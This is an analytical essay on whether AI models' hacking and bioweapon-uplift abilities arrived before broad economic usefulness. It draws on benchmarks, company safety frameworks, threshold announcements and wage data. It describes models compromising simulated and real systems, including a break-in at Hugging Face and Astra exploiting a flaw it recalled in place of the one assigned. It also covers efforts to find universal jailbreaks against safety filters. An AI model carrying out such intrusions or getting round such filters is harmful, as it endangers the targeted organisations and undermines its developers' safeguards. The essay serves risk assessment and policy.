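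The benefit to users was smaller still. New apps became more common in three of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four. The new apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet. The data also leave out software that companies write for themselves or sell to other businesses, including the product of the company He and colleagues studied.

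Programming tests may also exaggerate usefulness because real tasks are less tidy. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses data that OpenAI and Google published about their employees' use of AI. As Faisal reports, Naam puts the 80% horizon on this work at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long. Naam estimated the longer horizons from a general index of AI ability, not from METR's tests of the same models, so the exact ratios aren't reliable. Employees may also give AI some tasks that nobody could do. But OpenAI agrees that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original ones.

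METR's newer tasks provide similar evidence. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. However, METR rated Opus 5.5 as borderline on this task, an improvement from a year earlier, when every model was clearly inadequate.

Hacking performance should also fall in real conditions, since AISI's short tasks are as self-contained as METR's. It may fall less than programming performance when nobody is defending the target, because an attacker knows immediately whether an attack has worked, while a company may need months to learn whether new software is any good. It could fall more than programming performance when an alert defender is protecting the target.

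### One occupation compared with all the others

In programming, usefulness came first. GitHub launched Copilot, its autocomplete tool, in June 2022, and Demirer and colleagues estimate that autocomplete raised commits by about 40%. In early 2024, models still failed almost nine in ten of AISI's apprentice-level hacking tasks, and none completed an expert-level one until April 2025.

This comparison is somewhat biased against the claim that danger comes first. Autocomplete helped people who could already program, whereas AISI tested models working alone, which is harder. The same tools may have helped human attackers in 2022 without anyone measuring it. Autocomplete also raised releases by only 10%, and AI slowed experienced programmers in the 2025 trial. Even so, there was no period in which models were expert hackers but useless to programmers.

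In April 2026, Mythos Preview had just taken over a simulated company network, and developers at the company that He and colleagues studied were producing twice as many pull requests as a year earlier. But AI was less useful outside programming, and the best published score on the RLI was about 4%. Dangerous capabilities had therefore come before broad usefulness across occupations, but not before great usefulness in programming.

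Much of the gap between AI's performance at hacking and at freelance work is therefore a gap between programming and other work. By November, GPT-6 Astra could complete some programming tasks that take a person a week, but it still failed about four in five of the RLI's projects. Programming, a harmless skill, was as far ahead of general paid work as hacking was, so hacking probably came early because it depends on code rather than because it is dangerous.

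## What the cases share and how far they support the ordering

Hacking depends on code, which may explain why models became good at it so early, but that can't explain their early ability in virology. An explanation of all the cases also has to account for models' low scores on freelance work. The most useful evidence comes from models tested on both dangerous capabilities and economically useful work.

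### The same models on both kinds of test

Some of the best-known results cannbe paired with a score for freelance work, because neither o3 nor Mythos Preview has a published RLI score. Anthropic's later models are easier to compare, because the company releases each one in two forms. Fable, for the general public, has strict filters on hacking and biology, while Mythos, for vetted organisations, has looser ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 confirms that both forms have identical weights, the numbers that determine what a model can do, so Fable's freelance score can be paired with Mythos's hacking results.

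| Model | Available by | Result on a hazardous skill | RLI automation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | Outscored 94% of virology specialists | None published |
| Sonnet 4.5 | October 2025 | 80% success on hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes | 2.1% |
| Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Averaged 16 of 32 steps on The Last Ones | 4.17% |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts (later version: 6 of 10) | None published |
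| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts | 6.3% |
| Fable 5 / Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Modestly above Mythos Preview on exploit tests | 15.8% |
| Fable 5.1 / Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | 61.7% on CyScenarioBench | 17.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Solved Zero Energy in all 11 completed runs; top danger rating for hacking | 20.8% |
| Fable 5.2 / Mythos 5.2 | November 2026 | 76.3% on CyScenarioBench | 41.3% |

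GPT-6 Astra's rating comes from OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which says the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. CyScenarioBench tests offensive hacking, but its tasks vary by company, so scores are comparable only between models from the same company.

The contrast between hacking ability and freelance work is sharpest for GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that it averaged 71.4% on AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, but it did acceptable work on only 6.3% of freelance projects. Sonnet 4.5 was weak at both. Mazeika and colleagues accepted its work on 2.1% of projects, and it was reliable only on short hacking tasks. The large gap between hacking and freelance work therefore seems to have opened in early 2026, about a year after the one in virology.

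The published scores probably overstate the gap in April 2026. Anthropic told customers that Mythos 5 would be comparable to or somewhat stronger than Mythos Preview in most cases. If that also applies to freelance work, Mythos Preview might have scored well above 4.17%, the record at the time.

By November the gap had narrowed. The best automation rate had risen tenfold since February, but hacking scores had risen too, and high scores have less room to rise. Comparing odds (successes divided by failures) accounts for this. Between versions 5.1 and 5.2, Mythos's odds of success on CyScenarioBench doubled, from 1.6 to 3.2, while Fable's odds on the RLI more than tripled, from 0.22 to 0.70. Automation of freelance work was catching up, but unevenly, as Fable's automation rate had risen by only about two percentage points between versions 5 and 5.1.

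### Why some skills came early

Models learn fastest where a computer can check the result. It can do so in hacking, programming and the parts of AI research that have a fixed goal, but also in harmless work. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the model took 30 hours to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. The same model still failed most freelance projects.

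AI research is a good test of this explanation because a computer can check only some of it. Models beat skilled researchers at making training code faster. But when Kapoor and colleagues had frontier agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers. Both kinds of work could speed up AI development, so danger doesn't explain why models became good at one first.

Automatic checking explains models' early skill at virology less well. The virology test has an answer key, but a computer can't run a laboratory experiment to find out whether a model's advice works. SecureBio's more convincing explanation is that models absorbed the virologists' consensus from papers, forums and patents. A skill can apparently come early either because people have written a lot about it or because a computer can check the results, and both are true of hacking.

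As with Mythos Preview, Anthropic did not train Opus 5 specifically for hacking and thinks any hacking skill the model has probably comes from general improvement. But Opus 5 was much worse than Mythos 5 at exploiting flaws, so general improvement doesn't raise every hacking skill to the same level.

People also often say that hazard tests consist of text while freelance work is visual. This is only partly right, since about two-thirds of the virology questions include an image. The difference may be that the virology test requires a model to interpret images, whereas many RLI projects require it to produce them. Anthropic has published scores that help to separate these skills:

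| Model | Reading charts | Using a computer | Simulated robotics | RLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 44.8% | 83.5% | 27.6% | 17.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.0% | 79.5% | 29.8% | 20.8% |
| Opus 5.5 | 64.4% | 87.2% | 39.4% | 21.3% |
| Fable 5.2 | 73.4% | 89.3% | 64.9% | 41.3% |

GPT-6 Astra reads charts almost as well as Fable 5.2 but completes half as many projects, so an inability to read images is probably not its main weakness. Opus 5.5 scores nearly as high as Fable 5.2 on a general test of computer use, but that test may not capture skill with professional design software, which the Center for AI Safety considers a major weakness. The robotics scores track the RLI most closely, perhaps because many of the projects require 3D models or floor plans and so depend on spatial skill. But four models are too few to establish this, and Fable 5.2 also scores highest of the four on Anthropic's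 coding tests.

Employment has changed so little partly because many jobs require physical work, knowledge of the company or contact with clients, and because firms are slow to adopt new tools. These factors cannot explain low RLI scores, because the RLI leaves out physical work and client contact, and an agent can score well without any firm adopting it.

Physical work holds back danger too. Active Site's novices had models that could answer expert questions, but they still couldn't reliably assemble DNA.

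### When a 30% success rate is enough

An unreliable model may be more useful to an attacker than to a client. Suppose it succeeds on 30% of its attempts, each independent of the others. An attacker who needs to get in only once has an 83% chance of doing so within five tries (1 − 0.7⁵). A client who needs all five jobs done right has about a 0.2% chance (0.3⁵).

In AISI's tests, Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. The consultancy Airbus Protect (2026) makes a similar point about this result, calling a 70% failure rate catastrophic in defence. But the tests measured how often the model's attacks succeeded, so they don't show how often it would fail as a defender.

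The 30% figure is also rough. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported two completions in ten for GPT-5.5, and AISI later reported three. With three successes in ten, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 7% to 65%. The chance of at least one success in five independent tries would then be anywhere from 30% to over 99%.

The attacker's advantage comes mainly from being able to check results easily. A client could also order five versions and keep the best if it were easy to tell which was acceptable. But an intruder usually knows at once whether an attack has worked, while a client may have to open a 3D model and inspect it. The Center for AI Safety's reviewing agent, which sends poor work back for revision, improves results partly by doing some of this checking.

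Real attempts are rarely independent. A model that misunderstands a network on its first try may well make the same mistake on the next four. GPT-5, for example, always succeeded on about a third of METR's programming tasks close to its 50% time horizon and always failed on another third. If it had an even chance on each try at the rest, five tries would give at least one success on about 66% of the tasks, compared with 97% if every try at every task were an independent 50% chance.

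Failures can also alert defenders. Suppose each failed attempt has a 50% chance of locking the attacker out permanently. Five attempts, each with a 30% chance of success, would then give the attacker only about a 46% chance of succeeding at least once, instead of 83%.

An attacker willing to break into any organisation can reduce both problems by targeting a different one each time. Attacks on five companies with separate networks and security teams are closer to five independent attempts, although a model that lacks a necessary skill may fail at all of them. The 83% figure therefore applies better to a criminal gang looking for any victim than to a spy who wants one ministry's files.

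Retrying helps less in biology, where a failed experiment can waste days of work and use up materials. Reliability therefore matters more in biology, which is a reason to expect danger from hacking first. The evidence so far is consistent with this order.

### Whether the tests are comparable

The RLI counts only finished work that a client would accept, while most hazard tests count results that fall well short of actual harm. An equally strict hazard test would count only successful attacks on defended organisations, or working biological weapons. Nobody can ethically run such a test, so hazard scores will tend to be higher than they would be under the RLI's standard.

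Hazard scores also depend heavily on how hard the testers make the tasks. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but 42.4% on ExploitGym, although both test whether a model can exploit known flaws. It also mentions concerns that exposure to old flaws may have affected such results. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* adds a harder set of 226 hacking challenges. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 (38%) of them, while GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 34 of them.

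GPT-6 Astra's automation rate of 20.8% is far below 100% but only modestly below 38%. No one can say which comparison is fairer without scores from human hackers on the same tasks.

The lead of hazardous skills over useful ones mostly disappears when researchers compare them on similar tests. GPT-5.5 outscored every specialist on routine molecular biology as well as on virology, and hacking skill has grown at about the same rate as programming skill. These comparisons are stronger evidence about the ordering than any comparison of quiz results with freelance work.

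What researchers chose to measure, and when, may also distort the record. AISI has tracked hacking skill since 2023, whereas the RLI appeared only in October 2025. Researchers who test for danger before usefulness will tend to find danger first. They also chose tests that suit AI. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk about how AISI built its tests, explains that AISI committed early to automated testing, partly because it often had only a short time with a model before release. Tests that a computer can grade quickly are likely to cover the sort of task that models learn early.

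Some tests of ordinary work have the opposite bias. Brand and Burnham report that the makers of APEX-Agents used language models to help make its tasks harder, so its scores may understate how useful AI is in ordinary office work. Selection can also make dangerous capabilities seem to arrive later than they did. The first model to outscore the median virologist came out 14 months before the virology test. The larger problem is that people collect examples of early hazardous skills as evidence and pay less attention to early harmless ones, such as translation.

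The order also depends on how usefulness is measured. On GDPval's office tasks, models were near parity with professionals by October 2025 and had passed it by February 2026. That was after o3 outscored most virologists on virology questions in April 2025, but before a model first took over AISI's simulated company network in April 2026. GDPval probably overstates usefulness, but AISI's network was undefended, so anyone who dismisses GDPval as unrealistic has as much reason to be cautious about AISI's early results.

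Another objection is that recorded harm has been limited. Epoch AI notes that sceptics see GPT-5.5 as on par with Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks. If such skill were enough to cause a disaster, one might have happened in the months since both models appeared. Instead, most of the AI-assisted attacks the NCSC has described are basic.

This objection counts against anyone who treats a high test score as proof of danger but demands changes in employment as proof of usefulness. But a few months without a catastrophe are weak evidence that the risk is low. If AI had created a 10% yearly chance of a catastrophic attack in April 2026, the chance of reaching December without one would still have been about 93%. Broad automation would be much easier to detect, because it would show up month after month in employment and company accounts.

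### Do slow organisations slow attackers too?

Kapoor and colleagues expect organisational change to determine how quickly AI has effects, so they reject what they call technological determinism, the view that superintelligence will overcome obstacles such as regulation, professional norms and organisational inertia. They think many AI company leaders hold this view, and that some of the industry's strongest critics share its assumption that only the technology matters.

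They also disagree with people who treat existing institutions as fixed. In their view, obstacles can delay a technology for years, but people can remove them. They point out that self-driving cars meet resistance despite being safer than human drivers, and they want institutions to change so that people can benefit from AI. In medicine, that might mean finding out whether computer simulations could replace some drug testing.

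Attackers avoid many of these obstacles. A criminal gang doesn't need a regulator's approval or customers' trust, and it can try a new tool without retraining a large workforce. Anthropic expects people who could profit from cyberattacks to be motivated to get around its safeguards, so it doesn't assume they will be slow to want the technology.

But attackers face obstacles too. They have to choose targets, avoid arrest and turn access into money, and someone who wants a biological weapon needs a laboratory and materials. The NCSC's findings also suggest that many attackers work well below the best available level of skill. They may have little reason to change while old methods still work.

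Firms aren't always slow to adopt AI either. The payments company Stripe told Anthropic that Fable 5 had changed a codebase of 50 million lines in one day, a job that would have taken a team over two months. But quick adoption by individuals doesn't remove every delay in their organisation. AI companies have strong reasons to adopt their own tools, yet in August Anthropic thought that AI had not doubled the speed of its research.

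Organisational delay matters most for defence, because each organisation stays exposed to a flaw until it installs the fix. Slow organisations can thus prolong some of AI's dangers as well as delay its benefits. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want society to rely only on aligning models or restricting access to them. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence.

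If the claimed pace of change is right, harm is more likely to come before broad automation. But the argument is much stronger for cyberattacks than for biological weapons, where attackers face more physical obstacles.

### How the three claims stand

In tests, some dangerous skills came before broad usefulness if the freelance index is the measure of usefulness. Models outscored virologists and completed difficult hacking jobs while still failing most of the index's projects. But hacking did not come before programming, and the evidence doesn't show that dangerous biology came before routine biology. The tests therefore give little reason to think that skills come early because they are dangerous.

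The best evidence for the claim about capacity comes from hacking. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's real systems in July 2026, when the best published automation rate was 15.8%. The harm was serious by ordinary standards but far from mass harm. In biology, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, at a time when the same underlying model did acceptable work on 17.9% of freelance projects. If Anthropic is right, dangerous capacity came first in biology too. But Anthropic acknowledged some uncertainty, and no published laboratory trial has shown that newer models give novices this kind of help.

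The evidence can't yet settle whether serious harm from AI will come before broad automation. AI has contributed to computer intrusions and probably to fewer jobs for some early-career workers, but it has caused neither a known mass-casualty attack nor broad automation. Serious harm still seems more likely to come first, because a single successful attack could cause it, whereas broad automation requires many employers to change how they work.

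## When models crossed the companies' danger thresholds

AI companies have to decide how to release a model before anyone knows what harm it will cause, so OpenAI and Anthropic set capability thresholds in advance and judge each new model against them. Between May 2025 and September 2026, they announced that one model after another had crossed a threshold, or might have. The best of these models could still do only about a fifth of the RLI's freelance projects.

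In most cases the company couldn't rule out that the model was over the threshold, but hadn't shown that it was. GPT-6 Astra is the main exception. OpenAI first announced that it couldn't rule out the highest level of hacking skill, then ran more tests and concluded that the model had reached it.

### How a safety framework works

In a safety framework, a company describes a dangerous level of skill, explains how it will test for that skill, and commits to safeguards for any model that has it. Typical safeguards are filters that block dangerous requests and security measures to prevent theft of the model's weights.

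OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Its purpose is to prevent "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model at the High level needs strong safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level needs them during development too, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it. These are the levels for biology and hacking, where a "hardened" target is one with strong security:

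| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with a basic relevant technical background meaningful help that enables them to create known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, when connected to equipment, makes a regulated or new biological threat with no human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" with no human intervention, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal |

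To decide whether a model reaches the High level in biology, OpenAI compares the model's help with the tools people had in 2021. A model can therefore reach this level even if it adds nothing to what other public models already offer. Active Site's laboratory trial used a stricter baseline, since its control group could use the internet of 2025.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has two levels for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1, the level for known weapons, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain, and use, such weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

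The level for novel weapons, CB-2, concerns weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. The main barrier to developing them is a shortage of experts. A model reaches CB-2 if it would let a well-funded team do what otherwise requires one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. Anthropic measures a model's help against a baseline in which people have only the AI models of 2023.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In the September 2025 version, a model reaches the level for hacking or for weapons of mass destruction if it helps attackers enough to increase the expected amount of severe harm.

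The companies judge their own models. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group makes recommendations, which the company's leaders can accept or reject, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Anthropic calls its policy voluntary, and since February 2026 it has separated its own plans from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Crossing its thresholds for known and novel weapons still leads to safeguards, but Anthropic has dropped its promise to meet its recommended industry standard regardless of what its competitors do. It reasons that if one careful company paused while others continued, the least careful companies would determine the pace of development.

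### Early crossings that nobody could rule out

On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with safeguards designed for models that could help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic had ruled out this ability in every earlier model. It could not rule it out for Opus 4, though it had not established that the model had it.

Doubt was enough because the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force allowed the company to release a model with ordinary safeguards only if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Eight days before the release, Anthropic had narrowed the required security standard so that it no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders trying to steal the model. Anthropic (2026) calls this a minor revision.

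Anthropic may have taken its precaution before models had the capability it was meant to guard against. Active Site's trial of that summer's leading models found no clear benefit to novices doing laboratory work, though it couldn't rule one out. The results appeared nine months after Opus 4, so Anthropic couldn't have waited for them.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and operate a computer. The company treated the system as High in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. When Mazeika and colleagues tested ChatGPT agent on freelance work a few months later, it did acceptable work on 1.3% of the projects.

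In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and treated it as High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution. In March, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) extended the same treatment to a general-purpose model. OpenAI notes there that its tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do, so companies will tend to announce possible crossings early.

Once safeguards are in place, a company also has less reason to find out whether a model has really crossed a threshold. Anthropic acknowledges that it may then analyse the question in less detail, because the answer matters less to its overall assessment of risk. This is a sensible use of a safety team's time, but it leaves outsiders with a poor record of when models became dangerous.

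### Restricting Mythos Preview and guarding Fable 5

In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Mythos Preview because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic said at the time that it hoped to offer models of this ability to everyone once its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse.

The decision didn't depend on the two weapons thresholds. Anthropic reports hacking results separately from the tests for its scaling policy. Its summary of the results for Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, doesn't name any level the model had crossed. *CB Threat Models*, an outside summary of Anthropic's assessments, lists the known-weapons threshold as "likely crossed" for Mythos Preview.

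Two months later, on June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners. Fable 5 has filters, which are separate AI systems that detect dangerous requests. When they flag a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic set the filters cautiously, so they also flag harmless questions, including most of those about biology and chemistry. The filters were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

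Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a way to get round the filters on almost any request. They found none in over 1,000 hours, but AISI made progress towards one in a short initial test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent such jailbreaks completely and aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch people using them.

Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached the threshold for known weapons, while acknowledging that it was hard to be fully confident. It judged that the model fell short of the threshold for novel weapons, but called this "much less clear" than for earlier models.

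The strongest evidence for the novel-weapons level came from an exercise with a harmless purpose, protecting a crop against an imaginary disease. Six biologists, three of them plant disease specialists and three general microbiologists, each worked with an expert in using AI. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. The teams had 16 hours to produce plans that graders estimated would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

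If specialist knowledge made no difference, generalists would take the top two places one time in five, so the result fits Anthropic's view that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. But six teams are too few to rule out a modest advantage for specialists. Every team also had AI help, so the exercise can't show how far ahead the specialists would have been without it.

But Mythos 5 was weak at coming up with new ideas and recovering from serious mistakes. In a separate exercise, five teams used it to plan a biological catastrophe, and every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic concluded that the model couldn't replace most world-class experts, though it might in a few areas. The company also thought the model could probably speed up a well-funded team of experts and improve their chances of developing a new weapon.

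That last finding matters because Anthropic had changed the definition two weeks earlier. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the old wording focused on help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and Anthropic described the change as a clarification. Mythos 5 would probably have been harder to place below the old threshold, since Anthropic expected it to help expert teams. The change made less practical difference than it might have, because Anthropic put new biology filters on Fable 5 anyway.

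### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's rules are much stricter for a Critical model than for a High one. When OpenAI wrote them in April 2025, it hadn't yet worked out what safeguards a Critical model would need, so it committed to halting further development until it had.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It had come to this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of tests and expert opinion, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). No earlier model, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had gone above the High level.

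OpenAI moved its testing of Astra to isolated environments, encrypted the model's weights more strongly and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent. It paused only the work on Astra that didn't meet the new security requirements. This was arguably less than the halt its framework called for, although OpenAI had not yet concluded that Astra was Critical. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests this may have been the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing down one of its models because of hacking risks.

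OpenAI had already paused some other training runs for two weeks to improve security after its models broke into Hugging Face in July, and it held back its largest planned run for longer. Astra was not involved in the break-in. OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28, four days before it announced its verdict on Astra.

OpenAI learned little from the easiest tests. The tests it had used to identify High models were saturated, and Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench may have come partly from flaws it had seen in training. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different published one that it recalled.

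OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a replacement test that uses 20 serious security flaws made public more recently. Astra took control of the target far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and discovered and used two flaws nobody had reported before. OpenAI also found that Astra succeeded on 10 of 22 challenges in another new test, modelled on software the company uses internally, while GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on one.

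The most direct evidence came from laboratory attacks on widely used software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the software's source code and ordinary research tools. They watched for safety problems and checked the results, but they weren't allowed to suggest ideas or steer the model away from dead ends.

Astra had to break into a browser and the core of an operating system, using flaws it found itself. It broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts discovered that this copy lacked some of the public version's protections. They asked Astra to try the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. It took full control of the operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's access. OpenAI reported the flaws to the developers.

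This is much better evidence than a high score on a set of puzzles, because the software was real and the flaws were unknown. But readers could still disagree about whether it meets the threshold as worded. OpenAI requires success against "many" hardened systems and describes two such targets in detail. The security company Irregular, which tested Astra for OpenAI, also reports successful attacks on phones and cloud databases, but none on fully hardened targets. Astra solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges.

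A model can also reach OpenAI's threshold by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack. On Irregular's tests of long attacks, Astra solved nine of ten challenges at least once and succeeded in 59% of attempts on average, 32 percentage points more than GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI later found that Astra could take over a well-protected simulated network every time, though nobody was defending it. OpenAI's conclusion therefore seems reasonable, but another company could have called the results available in September borderline.

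OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on September 1 and released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra, less than four weeks after the first notice. At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities, and OpenAI planned to give more defenders access later. Astra refused 91.5% of harmful hacking requests in tests designed to trick it, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who kept trying could still expect to get past the refusals, so OpenAI also monitors accounts for misuse and can stop the model partway through a task. The company warned that these checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security.

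By OpenAI's measures, the same model was well short of the Critical threshold in biology. In a task that involved predicting how viruses that infect bacteria would evolve, its error score was 13.13. OpenAI had set 9.40 or lower as a possible sign of danger, though it acknowledges that choosing a cutoff for this task is difficult. Still, the model had shown no ability to design new biology comparable to its ability to break into a hardened browser by itself.

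### Governments and new rules

The US government took part in several of these decisions. Anthropic worked with the government to plan the release of Mythos 5, then had to suspend access to both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department used export controls to force the withdrawal on June 12, and that the models became available again on July 1. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

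In August, OpenAI voluntarily told the White House that it would delay Astra. The administration was still developing a process for evaluating models before release, and companies didn't know how long a review would take or who would have access to the models.

The Astra case also led OpenAI to revise its rules. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because models were reaching levels that had been hypothetical when it drew them up in 2023. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that companies should have to document the risks before continuing any major run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. While OpenAI worked on a framework for this, it kept using the existing levels, and in November it rated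 GPT-6.2 Astra as High for AI research.

### Which crossings the tests support

| Date | Model | Threshold | Company's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Opus 4 | Known weapons | Could not rule it out |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High, biology | Treated as crossed, without definitive evidence |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High, cybersecurity | Treated as crossed, as a precaution |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Known weapons | Likely crossed |
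| June 2026 | Mythos 5 | Known weapons | Treated as crossed |
| June 2026 | Mythos 5 | Novel weapons | Not crossed, but a less clear judgement than before |
| August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical, cybersecurity | Could not rule it out |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical, cybersecurity | Crossed, on the evidence of tests |

Only the September entry is based mainly on a model doing what the threshold describes. The precautionary entries show when a company began to have serious doubts, which may be well before a model had the capability, so they may exaggerate how far danger precedes usefulness. ChatGPT agent could do 1.3% of the freelance projects when OpenAI treated it as dangerous in biology, while GPT-6 Astra could do 20.8% when OpenAI concluded it was Critical in hacking. The second case still shows a large gap between danger and broad usefulness, but a much smaller one than the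 earliest announcements suggest.

The two thresholds aren't equally high, however, and Astra's rating is for the more serious of OpenAI's levels. Models may well have passed the High level in hacking long before September. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rated only High, had taken part in the break-in at Hugging Face. The date of a crossing can therefore be too late if the crossing was confirmed, or too early if it was precautionary.

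Companies are right to choose safeguards by treating a model as dangerous when nobody can prove that it isn't, since a missed danger could do far more harm than an unnecessary filter. But the tests of Astra are better evidence than all the earlier precautionary ratings of whether dangerous capabilities came before broad economic usefulness.

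## Where a warning threshold should sit

OpenAI and Anthropic set their thresholds at particular levels of dangerous capability. A simpler plan would be to tighten the rules only once AI can do most paid work. That plan could use the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

OpenAI wrote this definition in 2018 to describe its mission, not to trigger safeguards. Principles it published in 2026 put less weight on AGI, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). But anyone who plans to deal with AI's dangers "once we have AGI" is in effect using the definition as a trigger. US wage figures show why it would be a bad trigger.

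### What a wage index would miss

Suppose a government kept an index of the share of US wages that goes to work AI can do. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) gives employment and mean pay for about 830 occupations in May 2025. Multiplying the two gives each occupation's total wages. These three occupations come closest to hacking, dangerous biology and AI research:

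| Occupation | Employees | Mean annual pay | Total wages | Share of all wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information security analysts | 190,650 | $132,510 | $25.3 billion | 0.23% |
| Microbiologists | 18,940 | $97,600 | $1.8 billion | 0.02% |
| Computer and information research scientists | 37,200 | $153,930 | $5.7 billion | 0.05% |
| All three | 246,790 | $133,060 | $32.8 billion | 0.30% |
| All US occupations | 155,495,730 | $69,770 | $10.85 trillion | 100% |

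If AI mastered all three occupations, the index would rise by 0.3 points out of 100. Mastering fast-food and counter work would raise it nearly four times as much.

Occupations correspond only roughly to hazardous skills. Security analysts mostly defend networks, and the figures leave out the self-employed. But the index stays low even under a broader definition. Adding the country's 1.7 million software developers brings it to 2.6%. If AI could do every job in the Bureau's computing, mathematics and science categories, the index would be about 7%, far short of "most" work.

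The index barely moves because wages don't measure possible damage. An employer pays a microbiologist for useful work, and the harm that someone else could do with the same knowledge doesn't affect the salary. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) cites estimates that COVID-19 cost the world trillions of dollars in lost output. One trillion dollars is about 540 times what US employers pay microbiologists in a year. The 2017 NotPetya cyberattack did an estimated $10 billion of damage, equal to about 40% of the yearly wages of all US security analysts.

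The index also gives small occupations small weights, even though the scarcity of some expertise helps protect the public. Few people know how to make a biological weapon, and even fewer want to. A model that gave that knowledge to anyone who asked would remove much of this protection but change the index by only a fiftieth of a point.

Economic measures are still somewhat informative about danger. AI models' hacking skill has grown at about the same rate as their programming skill, and Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking ability to general improvement, so a measure of general ability should rise along with some hazardous skills. Economic measures also track exposure, which matters because an agent with access to thousands of companies' payment systems can do more damage than the same agent with no customers. If the concern is job losses, economic measures are the right ones to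 watch.

The right level for a warning threshold is hard to choose. When Mythos Preview first took over AISI's simulated network, the best published RLI score was about 4%, so a threshold of 3% would have given a little warning. But nobody could have known to choose 3% without testing hacking directly, and a government with good hacking tests doesn't need to infer hacking skill from performance on freelance work.

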